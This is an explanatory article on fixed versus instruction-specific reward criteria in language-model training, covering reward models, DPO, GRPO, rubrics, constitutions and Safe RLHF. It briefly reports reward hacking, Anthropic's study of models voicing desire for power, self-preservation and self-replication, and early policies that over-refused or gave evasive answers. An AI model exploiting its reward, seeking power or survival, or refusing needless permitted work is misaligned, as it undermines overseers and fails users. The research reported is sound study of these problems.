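# Fixed and instruction-specific reward criteria in reinforcement learning for language models

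## What is a reward criterion, and what does it mean for one to be fixed?

In one of the later stages of training an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the model writes responses to a large set of instructions, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The number is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. Every reward is based on a reward criterion, which is a standard for what makes one response better than another. For example, a criterion might be that the response helps the user, does no harm, or keeps to the four lines the user wanted.

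For several years, developers relied on a few criteria that applied to every request, the best known being helpfulness and harmlessness. Since 2025, many researchers have instead trained models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or a model writes for a single instruction. The two approaches use mostly the same training methods but differ in where the reward comes from.

### From pretrained model to assistant

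During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of documents. The result is not yet an assistant. Lambert (2025) illustrates the difference in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some unrelated facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

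The first step is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining, and learns to answer. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, whose training recipe became standard around the release of ChatGPT. But each example gives the model only one response to imitate, token by token, and doesn't indicate which of two passable responses is better.

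Preference data supplies that information. Annotators read several responses to the same prompt and rank them. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to define quality explicitly. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a way to handle goals that are hard to specify.

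People cannot rank every response that the policy will produce in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. The usual form rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which every item has a hidden strength and the stronger item wins more often, though not always. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_c$ the response the annotator chose, $y_r$ the response the annotator rejected, and $r(x,y)$ the score that the reward model gives. Then the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is

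$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores have an even chance. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the whole collection of comparisons, which pushes the chosen response's score above the other's. Only the difference matters: if every score rose by ten points, no prediction would change, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

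In the last step the policy writes responses to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first part is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the instruction-tuned model it started as. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard enough to maximize its reward will exploit its errors. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*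 (2026), a review, calls RLHF "fiddly" and lists among its documented failures reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not.

Training recipes have since grown. Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, then a short stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. The reward in that last stage comes from checking a result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, so it needs no preference model. Lambert reports that leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of such stages. Tasks whose answers a program cannot check still need a proxy for human preference.

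### Judges

Instead of training a reward model, developers can prompt a general language model to grade responses. A model used this way is called a judge. In MT-Bench, an early and influential test of chat models, the judge's prompt contains a question and two answers, with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore length and order of presentation, and to name a winner or declare a tie. Other judges score one response at a time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge that gives a score from 1 to 10. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) averaged 25 scores from its judge, each from 0 to 100, because a single score from a language model is noisy.

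Lambert finds that judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks that test how well a scorer agrees with known preferences. Their advantage is that their criteria are easier to change. A reward model learns its criteria from thousands of comparisons, so changing them means collecting data and training again. A judge is given its criteria as text, which developers can rewrite in a minute or just as easily vary for every instruction. If a criterion only requires counting or matching, as a word limit does, developers can use a verifier program, which is code that checks it exactly.

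### Two ways of learning from a score

Work on rubrics mostly uses one of two training algorithms. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of a better and a worse response and trains the policy on them with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

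The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward model's score replaced by the policy's own log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does. Training therefore only raises the log-ratio of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The pairs need not come from people. Viswanathan and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from the starting model, scored both against a checklist, and labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen. They call their method reinforcement learning, as much of the literature does, although with DPO the responses are usually collected beforehand and the policy gets no reward for new ones.

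Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does score new responses as training goes on. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses (Gunjal and colleagues used sixteen), and each response $y_i$ receives a reward $R_i$. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages, as Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, set out:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G) + \epsilon}.$$

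The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. If four responses earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes the two responses with positive advantages more likely and the other two less likely. The algorithm also caps how much any one update can gain by changing a response's probability, and the KL penalty from RLHF normally stays in place.

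If all the responses in a group satisfy a criterion equally well, the criterion adds the same amount to each reward in a weighted sum. Subtracting the mean removes that amount, so the criterion has no effect on training for that prompt. A standard such as "the response is polite" may therefore be sound and still have no effect. DPO compares responses within a pair and GRPO within a group, and all the responses in a pair or group answer the same prompt. Because neither loss compares responses to different instructions, the algorithms do not require the criteria to be the same from one instruction to the next.

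### Fixed and instruction-specific criteria

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write a reward built from criteria as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y).$$

Here $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight, and $s$ is the score that a judge or verifier program gives the response on that criterion. The scores can be combined in other ways, but a weighted sum is enough to show how fixed and instruction-specific criteria differ. Fixed criteria use the same list $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and the same weights for every instruction $x$, while an instruction-specific rubric may vary the list, its length and the weights with $x$.

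A user might ask for a four-line farewell message to a colleague, with no mention of her new employer. "Is the response helpful?" is a fixed criterion because it applies equally to this request and to a question about income tax. A rubric written for this request would have items such as "Does the message have exactly four lines?" and "Does it avoid naming the new employer?", which are useless for the tax question.

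The prompt $x$ still appears inside $s$ when the criteria are fixed, so the verdict can still depend on the instruction. A judge reads the instruction before deciding whether the response is helpful, and a capable judge may well check details such as the number of lines. A reward model also receives the prompt along with the response. Fixed criteria can therefore cover the particulars of an instruction, but only if the scorer works them out itself, and it must do so again for each response. Viswanathan and colleagues see this as the weak point of the plain judge, which has to decide what to look for as well as grade it. A written rubric sets the list once, so the same items apply to every response in the pair or group. How much this helps depends on how well the judge finds the particulars unaided, which is an empirical question.

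Most practical rewards fall between one universal standard and a list of criteria written for a single request. At the general end, a reward model or plain judge returns one overall score. Some developers instead name a few attributes to score. In the UltraFeedback scheme, which Viswanathan and colleagues used for comparison, a judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and the reward is the average of the four scores. A generic rubric is a written list of checks used for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried one with equally weighted items such as "response is concise".

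A rubric for a domain is narrower. According to Shan and Shao, the developers of the language model GLM-5 defined criteria for chat and role-playing data that include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. These criteria would not suit a tax calculation. Li and colleagues object that domain criteria still cannot identify what matters most in an individual question. They use a separate rubric for each question, with about eleven items on average. Roughly a quarter of the items penalise common failures such as unsupported claims. Gunjal and colleagues' instruction-specific rubrics have 7 to 20 items, each labelled by importance. A rubric made up entirely of yes/no questions, as in the work of Viswanathan and colleagues, is a checklist.

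A reward can be partly fixed and partly instruction-specific. Criteria and weights can vary separately. For example, a developer could use the same list of attributes for every instruction but give accuracy more weight for a medical question and tone more weight for a letter of condolence. One reward can also combine fixed and instruction-specific criteria, as when Viswanathan and colleagues add the same "universal requirement" to every checklist they generate.

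### Constitutions and rubrics in one notation

Shan and Shao express this range in probability notation, with $\mathcal{R}$ standing for a set of criteria. A constitution, a written set of general principles for judging responses to any request, corresponds to a prior distribution $P(\mathcal{R})$ because it specifies what counts as quality before anyone has seen an instruction. A rubric for a domain $\mathcal{D}$ is an instance of $P(\mathcal{R} \mid \mathcal{D})$, and a rubric for one instruction $x$ is an instance of $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$. A generic rubric is close to the prior because it hardly depends on the instruction.

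Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model critiques and compares responses using written principles, is the limiting case, because its criteria come from the same set for every instruction and conditioning on $x$ changes nothing. At the other extreme, most methods that write a rubric per instruction produce only one for each $x$. That rubric is a point estimate, which leaves out other rubrics that would have been equally reasonable. Shan and Shao suggest averaging the reward over several plausible rubrics so that the policy cannot exploit the wording of any one of them, but they call this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

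The terms "prior" and "posterior" apply only loosely here. Shan and Shao call their framework an analytical abstraction for organising methods and state that it does not imply exact Bayesian inference. That would require explicit priors, likelihoods, observations and calibrated uncertainty, which most of the systems they survey lack. When a language model writes a checklist for Ana's farewell message, it generates text from a prompt, and no step applies Bayes' rule. It is therefore safer to read $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$ as "conditional on the instruction" than as a "posterior". The notation is still useful because it represents a constitution and a checklist as the same sort of object at different levels of generality.

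It leaves one thing out. The symbol $\mathcal{R}$ presupposes criteria that somebody has put into words, and a plain reward model has none.

### Explicit criteria and specific criteria

Whether criteria are explicit and whether they are specific to the instruction are separate properties, though discussions of rubrics often conflate them. Criteria are explicit when the scorer works from stated items rather than an overall impression. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes three degrees of explicitness, borrowed from educational assessment. A holistic evaluation gives one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, as the UltraFeedback scheme does. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a minimal proposition that is either true or false of the response. Explicit criteria can still be general, as in a constitution,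 whose stated principles apply to every instruction.

The experiment of Gunjal and colleagues happens to cover all four combinations.

| | Same standard for every instruction | Standard specific to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **No stated items** | Direct-Likert: the judge sees the prompt and response and gives a mark from 1 to 10 | Reference-Likert: the judge also sees a reference answer to that prompt and gives a mark from 1 to 10 |
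| **Stated items** | RaR-Predefined: a generic rubric, equal weights | RaR-Explicit and RaR-Implicit: a rubric written for the prompt |

Both variants in the bottom right cell, RaR-Explicit and RaR-Implicit, use explicit criteria in the sense above. The words "Explicit" and "Implicit" in their names refer to aggregation, the step that turns the criteria into one reward. In RaR-Explicit, the judge gives a verdict on each item, and a formula adds up the verdicts. In RaR-Implicit, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark.

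Reference-Likert shows that a reward can be tailored to a question without a rubric. The judge can infer a good deal about what the question requires from a reference answer, and no one has to list those requirements as separate items.

An experiment that compares only a plain judge with an instruction-specific rubric changes both properties at once, so a gain could come from either. The policy may do better because the rubric contains the right questions for the instruction, or because any list of narrow questions would have made the judge more reliable. Comparing RaR-Predefined with RaR-Explicit comes closer to isolating specificity, since both use stated items and add up separate verdicts. However, RaR-Explicit has unequal weights, and the model that wrote its rubrics saw the reference answers, so any advantage may come partly from those answers. Reference-Likert is the natural comparison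 for checking how much the reference answers contribute.

The design of Viswanathan and colleagues separates the properties less cleanly. Their plain judge is closely matched to the checklist grader, with the same model, a nearly identical prompt and the same twenty-five samples. But it lacks both the checklist, which is explicit and specific at once, and the verifier programs that check some of the items. Of their baselines, the UltraFeedback scheme is closest to a generic rubric. It rates responses out of five on four broad attributes, while a checklist splits the request into narrow yes/no items, so the two differ in how finely they divide quality as well as in whether the criteria fit the instruction.

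## Why did training pipelines settle on helpfulness and harmlessness?

The best-known fixed criteria come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to call an AI system aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these criteria because the three words are "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want from such a system.

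The words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" each came with a few short notes. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task as concisely as it can, asks for details it needs, and ideally redirects an ill-informed request, such as one to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care when giving sensitive or consequential advice.

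Askell and colleagues called these criteria subtle and ambiguous, and expected them to conflict. They also wrote that what counts as harmful varies with the culture, user, query, time and place. So they fixed the headings and a few notes, and let whoever judged a response decide whether it met the criteria. They saw the breadth of the criteria as an advantage, because an assistant that accepts any text can fail in countless ways, and a broad definition encourages examiners to test for many of them.

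The judge prompt for harmlessness in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses nearly the same wording as the 2021 notes, turned into yes-or-no questions for a language model. The questions cover whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care.

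### How honesty lost its place

Honesty soon stopped being a separate target, mainly because human raters can't easily judge it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They pointed out that honesty depends on how a model's statements relate to its beliefs, and that nobody could determine what a model believes. They measured truthfulness instead, for example by counting how often a model made up information when its task was to work from a supplied text.

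Anthropic's next paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), treated honesty as part of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, and the reward model learned similar preferences. It chose the better response in 86% of a set of hand-written comparisons, but its three most confident mistakes all favoured a polished, misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. One of those answers explained the American presidential election and gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. Bai and colleagues concluded that methods other than human feedback would probably work better for honesty.

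### What the raters decided

The two laboratories gave their raters very different amounts of guidance. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting potentially harmful text. The contractors received detailed written instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat. They had to infer what the user wanted and rank the responses, taking truthfulness and possible harm into account. When the criteria conflicted, as when a user requested something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". They explained that any other rule for training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work.

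The team also had trouble using harm as a single label. Early in the project, contractors marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. For example, toxic sentences are harmful coming from a chatbot but useful to someone training a toxicity detector. For evaluation, the team replaced the question with narrower yes/no questions, such as whether the response denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Another item on the form asked whether the response satisfied the constraint given in the instruction, so the wording stayed the same but the rater had to identify the constraint in each instruction.

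Bai and colleagues deliberately gave crowdworkers less guidance. They wrote that they did not aim to define helpfulness or harmlessness, and they let the workers apply their own intuitions. They reasoned that human feedback is most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. They hoped that varied data from many people would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked set. In practice, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers vetted them by the quality of their writing rather than by how well their choices agreed with anyone else's.

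Bai and colleagues did fix the division into two tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything that could be done in text, and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help to plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response. The first round yielded 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 more for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

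When the researchers labelled some of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. These two figures describe different pairs of people judging different responses, so OpenAI's screening and written instructions may not explain the difference. OpenAI also recruited a second group of raters who took no screening test, and they agreed with one another 77% of the time.

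### Two criteria that pull against each other

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by training reward models on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. A model trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about the other criterion would have scored near chance, so a score well below it means the model had learned something close to the opposite. This is presumably because the response most helpful to someone planning a bank robbery is the one labeled worse in the harmlessness data.

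Training on both kinds of data mostly solved the problem for large reward models. When the researchers multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, the smallest model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest, with 52 billion parameters, lost 1.5%. Bai and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the mixture may first classify the conversation and then score the response by the standard that suits it. If so, the reward model was already applying different, unwritten standards to different prompts.

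The policies were harder to balance. Many early ones gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the data. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on a harmful request. Workers in the harmlessness task always continued the conversation from the more harmful response, so the data contained few examples of a good reply deep in a hostile conversation. The word "harmless" left much open, and the labelling procedure had turned it into something like "refuses". The researchers had hoped for a "hostage negotiator" that would explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly corrected the imbalance, and crowdworkers found the final model both very helpful and much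 less harmful than one trained for helpfulness alone.

### Written rules and principles

DeepMind tried to reduce this ambiguity by splitting the broad criteria into rules. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow, a dialogue agent that answers factual questions and can search the web for evidence. They began with "helpful, correct, and harmless", replacing honesty with correctness because their methods did not address honesty directly. They broke these goals into 23 rules that applied to every conversation. One rule forbids threatening statements, and another forbids financial advice but allows general questions about investment.

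DeepMind gave raters two tasks to train Sparrow. For the first, they chose the best of several next replies by their own overall judgment. For the second, they saw a single rule, held a conversation designed to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether it had. DeepMind trained a preference reward model on the choices and a rule reward model to predict whether a response broke a given rule, then used both to train the policy. Sparrow broke the rule being tested in 8% of these conversations, and raters preferred its replies more often than those of the baselines.

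Glaese and colleagues argue that umbrella terms such as "toxicity" are ambiguous, and that asking raters about one rule at a time yields more targeted judgments and more efficient reward models. They wrote short rules that a rater could understand without reading the others. Raters still disagreed about some violations, and the team said the list was incomplete. In the previous section's terms, Sparrow's rules were an early generic rubric, scored by a trained model instead of a prompted judge.

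Anthropic's researchers then replaced the human raters for harmlessness with a language model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the model read a conversation, two responses and one principle from the constitution, and selected the response that better fit the principle. A reward model learned from these comparisons. People still judged helpfulness. The developers fixed the list of principles, and the language model determined how a principle applied to a particular case. Drawing a principle at random for each comparison made the reward model more robust than using the same principle throughout.

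### Keeping the scores apart

Bai and colleagues had trained one reward model on comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the data implicitly set the balance between them. In 2023 several groups separated the two. For the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and asked human evaluators to judge the same two qualities.

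The UltraFeedback scheme from the previous section divided quality into four fixed attributes, none of them harmlessness, and used a language model to score responses. According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), a reward model trained on this data alone beat open-source reward models by more than 6.3 percent in average accuracy. Adding other public datasets raised accuracy by a further 3.1 percent when each UltraFeedback response had one overall score and by 4.2 percent when it had separate attribute scores, so scoring the attributes separately helped by only about one point.

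Safe RLHF gave harm a different role from helpfulness altogether. Dai and colleagues, in *Safe RLHF* (2023), collected separate judgments of the two and trained a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a *cost model* $c$ for harm. The policy then maximizes one subject to a limit on the other:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x,y)\,] \le d.$$

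The developer chooses the threshold $d$ in advance. To train with this threshold, the algorithm maximizes $r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)$, as set out in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025). The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. It rises during training while the average $c(x,y)$ is above $d$ and falls once the average is below it, so nobody has to guess in advance how much helpfulness to give up for each unit of harm avoided.

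A limit of this kind needs a score whose level means something, and an ordinary reward model doesn't provide one, since only differences between its scores matter. Safe RLHF solves this with an extra label. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lays out the procedure, raters compare two responses for safety and also mark each one as safe or unsafe. Let $y_h$ be the more harmful response and $y_s$ the safer one, and let each label $u$ be $+1$ for unsafe and $-1$ for safe. The loss for the pair is

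$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_h)-c(x,y_s)\big) - \log\sigma\big(u_h\,c(x,y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(u_s\,c(x,y_s)\big).$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again. The other two push the cost of an unsafe response above zero and the cost of a safe one below it, which makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe for every prompt.

However, the limit applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues first wrote it for every possible response, then changed it to an expectation because they could not guarantee the stricter version. Suppose $d$ is zero, nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, so the policy passes despite one plainly harmful response. Chittepu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, also object that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model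 satisfies even the average limit. They replace it with a limit that must hold with high probability.

Researchers were still treating helpfulness and harm as separate quantities in July 2026. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors to Safe RLHF that change the form of the constraint or the training algorithm. It proposes instead to leave the model's weights unchanged and trade helpfulness against harm while the model generates text.

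### Reasons for a short, fixed list

Developers stated some of their reasons, and others have to be reconstructed from how the pipelines worked. The most practical reason is that fixed criteria take less labour. Glaese and colleagues say they wrote short rules so that raters could grasp each one quickly. The wider argument, that a shared standard takes less work to write, is a reconstruction. A shared standard needs one set of instructions and one tutorial for the whole project, whereas instruction-specific criteria need a new list for every request. InstructGPT's reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts. Language models could not yet draft criteria well, so people would have had to write 33,000 lists before anyone ranked a response.

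A shared standard also lets developers train one reward model on comparisons from every kind of request. This reason is also inferred, but Bai and colleagues supply evidence for it. Their reward models became steadily more accurate as they added comparisons, and large models trained on both dialogue and summarization data did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. The variety of real requests made pooling attractive. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's data, while classification and question answering, which automatic metrics handle best, made up only about 18%.

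A desire to make scores comparable across prompts is a weak explanation for why developers chose fixed criteria, because the Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt. Safe RLHF did need comparable scores, but it got them from the safe/unsafe labels, not from a fixed criterion.

*Constitutional AI* gives transparency as one reason for training a model on a constitution. Anyone can read a published list of principles and ask whether a model follows it. This reason applies less well to criteria that exist only as names. Outsiders could read that Anthropic's first assistant was trained to be "harmless", but a small group of crowdworkers defined the word in practice through their choices. Bai and colleagues did publish their helpfulness comparisons, so outsiders could partly check what "helpful" had come to mean.

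The last reason, again mostly a reconstruction, is that a limit on harm should not depend on how a user words a request. Someone who wants instructions for a bomb may present the request as research for a novel, and criteria written from the request alone could reward only a vivid and technically convincing scene. Askell and colleagues came close to this point when they wrote that an assistant should ideally recognize disguised attempts to get help with harmful acts. A fixed limit can still lead to different verdicts in different contexts. The toxicity detector example shows that the same text can be harmful in one setting and useful in another, so a judge may need to know a good deal about the request to apply an unchanging rule correctly.

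### One general principle or several specific ones

These reasons don't determine how general a fixed principle should be. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They studied five traits that a model might express in its answers: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They noted that they were studying statements, and that a model may write about wanting power without wanting anything.

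For each trait, a language model generated nearly 20,000 questions, and another model wrote two responses to each. A third model, which had 175 billion parameters and had not been trained as an assistant, then chose between the responses according to a principle, and a reward model learned from its choices. Each trait had four specific principles, such as "Which of these responses indicates less of a desire for power and control?" The general alternative amounted to "do what's best for humanity" and had nine phrasings, including "Which response from the AI assistant is less existentially risky for the human race?" In both cases, the researchers picked one phrasing at random for each comparison.

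Kundu and colleagues trained three reward models in this way.

| Reward model | Questions | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | About 99,000, on the five traits | Four for each trait |
| Special good-for-humanity | The same questions, with the same responses | Nine general phrasings |
| General good-for-humanity | 97,706, on a wider range of traits | The same nine phrasings |

The trait model and the special good-for-humanity model differ only in their principles, so comparing them isolates the effect of those principles. The test used nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 items, on traits close to the original five. Each item paired a harmless answer with a risky one, and the researchers counted how often each reward model scored the harmless answer higher. The trait model, which used specific principles, did slightly better on average. The good-for-humanity model, which used a general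 principle, nearly matched it on some traits, but on statements of self-identity it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time.

The order changed on ordinary harmfulness, where both good-for-humanity models beat the trait model on 500 comparisons in which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful response. The general model even beat a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its advantage over the special model came from its wider range of questions, since both used the same principles. The general principle worked well on the nine trait tests only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters. The next size down, 52 billion, did much worse.

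The researchers then trained three policies from the same starting model on the same prompts. One took its reward from the general good-for-humanity model. The second used a version of that model also trained on human judgments of helpfulness. The third used a standard constitutional reward model, trained on the same helpfulness data and on the harmlessness principles from the original *Constitutional AI*. Crowdworkers rated the second policy as helpful as the third and nearly as harmless, although its reward model was trained on no data aimed at conventional harms. The second policy also expressed much less desire for power or survival than the third. Some of that evidence came from a trait reward model's scores for answers to 65 questions, which the team had selected because an earlier model kept failing them, but separate multiple-choice tests gave similar results.

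Training on the general principle without any helpfulness data produced a poor assistant. After about 250 steps, the policy became evasive and began many answers with phrases like "I am not designed to". It had the safest automatic harmfulness score of the three, because that score does not penalize evasion. Crowdworkers rated it lower because the researchers had told them to mark down needless evasion. Bai and colleagues had met the same problem a year earlier, and it explains why helpfulness remained a separate criterion even when one sentence about humanity could replace much of the list on harm.

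Kundu and colleagues conclude that detailed principles still give finer control over particular harms, and self-identity is the clearest case. They suggest that this trait has only a tenuous connection to the good of humanity, so the general principle gives a model little guidance on it. The specific principles gave more, and one of them favored the response that best fitted the views of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who argued that personal identity matters less than people suppose. Readers may disagree with that choice, but they can see that someone made it. Under the general principle, what counts as good for humanity depends on the model's interpretation, which is shaped by its training data. Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem" because any such interpretation will be bound to a culture and is likely to vary with language and period.

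Even the specific principles in this experiment were broad compared with later rubrics. Nearly 20,000 questions about power shared the same four sentences, so those sentences were closer to a rubric for a domain than to one for an instruction. The experiment shows what developers gain by naming a type of harm, but it did not test criteria written for a single request.

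## What do fixed criteria miss in a particular instruction?

The best defence of fixed criteria is that how helpful a response is already depends on the instruction. If a judge knew exactly how helpful each response would be to the person who wrote the instruction, it would rank the responses as that person would after checking every detail, and no rubric could improve the ranking.

Work on reward models often treats the reward as depending on both the prompt and the response. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes a useful reward as a complex function of the two together. Scoring responses well requires understanding the prompt, so developers usually build reward models by fine-tuning large language models. Some fixed lists of criteria mention the instruction directly. In *IRPM* (2026), a method for training language models as judges, the judge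 scores every response under the same six headings. Under the first, it checks whether the response follows "all explicit and implicit instructions, constraints, and formatting requirements in the prompt", which covers anything a checklist drawn from the prompt could contain.

The case against fixed criteria therefore has to rest on the judges and the weights, not on what the criteria leave out. Judges are imperfect and may answer one broad question less reliably than several narrow ones, and the weights stay the same when users' priorities differ.

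### A constraint lost in the overall mark

The scoring prompt that Viswanathan and colleagues gave their judge includes a sample instruction with six requirements. The user wants a vegan meat substitute for someone allergic to soy and gluten, in one sentence, with a factually detailed and humorous explanation. One sample answer recommends mushrooms because they brown well and are rich in glutamates. It gets 100 out of 100 for factual detail, although it "fails to be humorous". Another has a joke about dead animals but no facts about mushrooms, and gets 0 for factual detail.

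Separate marks for detail and humour show what each answer lacks. A judge that gives one overall mark has to decide how far a good joke makes up for missing facts, and you can't tell from that mark which requirement the answer failed. If an instruction has six requirements, including a joke and no soy, an answer that meets five of them might get 85 whether it lacks the joke or contains soy.

Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing a trained reward model called Skywork, a plain judge, and a judge with a checklist on three pairs of responses. Both judges are the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

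| Request | Response | Skywork | Plain judge | Checklist judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish | Correct translation | 25.5 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| | Garbled text in several languages | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Make a sentence with "dense" | Sentence about closely packed trees | 33.1 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| | Sentence about dense vegetation | 8.0 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Explain how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service | Answer in English | 77.2 | 100.0 | 83.6 |
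| | Answer that lapses into Chinese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.6 |

The plain judge gave full marks to both the correct translation and the garbled one. Nearly all of the 25 samples behind each score must have been 100, so more samples would not have helped. With the checklist, the judge had to answer whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation. A verifier program also passed the garbled text, so the checklist caught the failure only because it gave the judge narrower questions.

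The translation pair shows that a plain judge can miss a gross failure, but not how often this happens, since Viswanathan and colleagues present the pairs as illustrations and give no count. The plain judge did reject the answer that lapsed into Chinese. Skywork separated the two translations without a checklist, so the miss is due to that judge and its prompt, not to fixed criteria in general.

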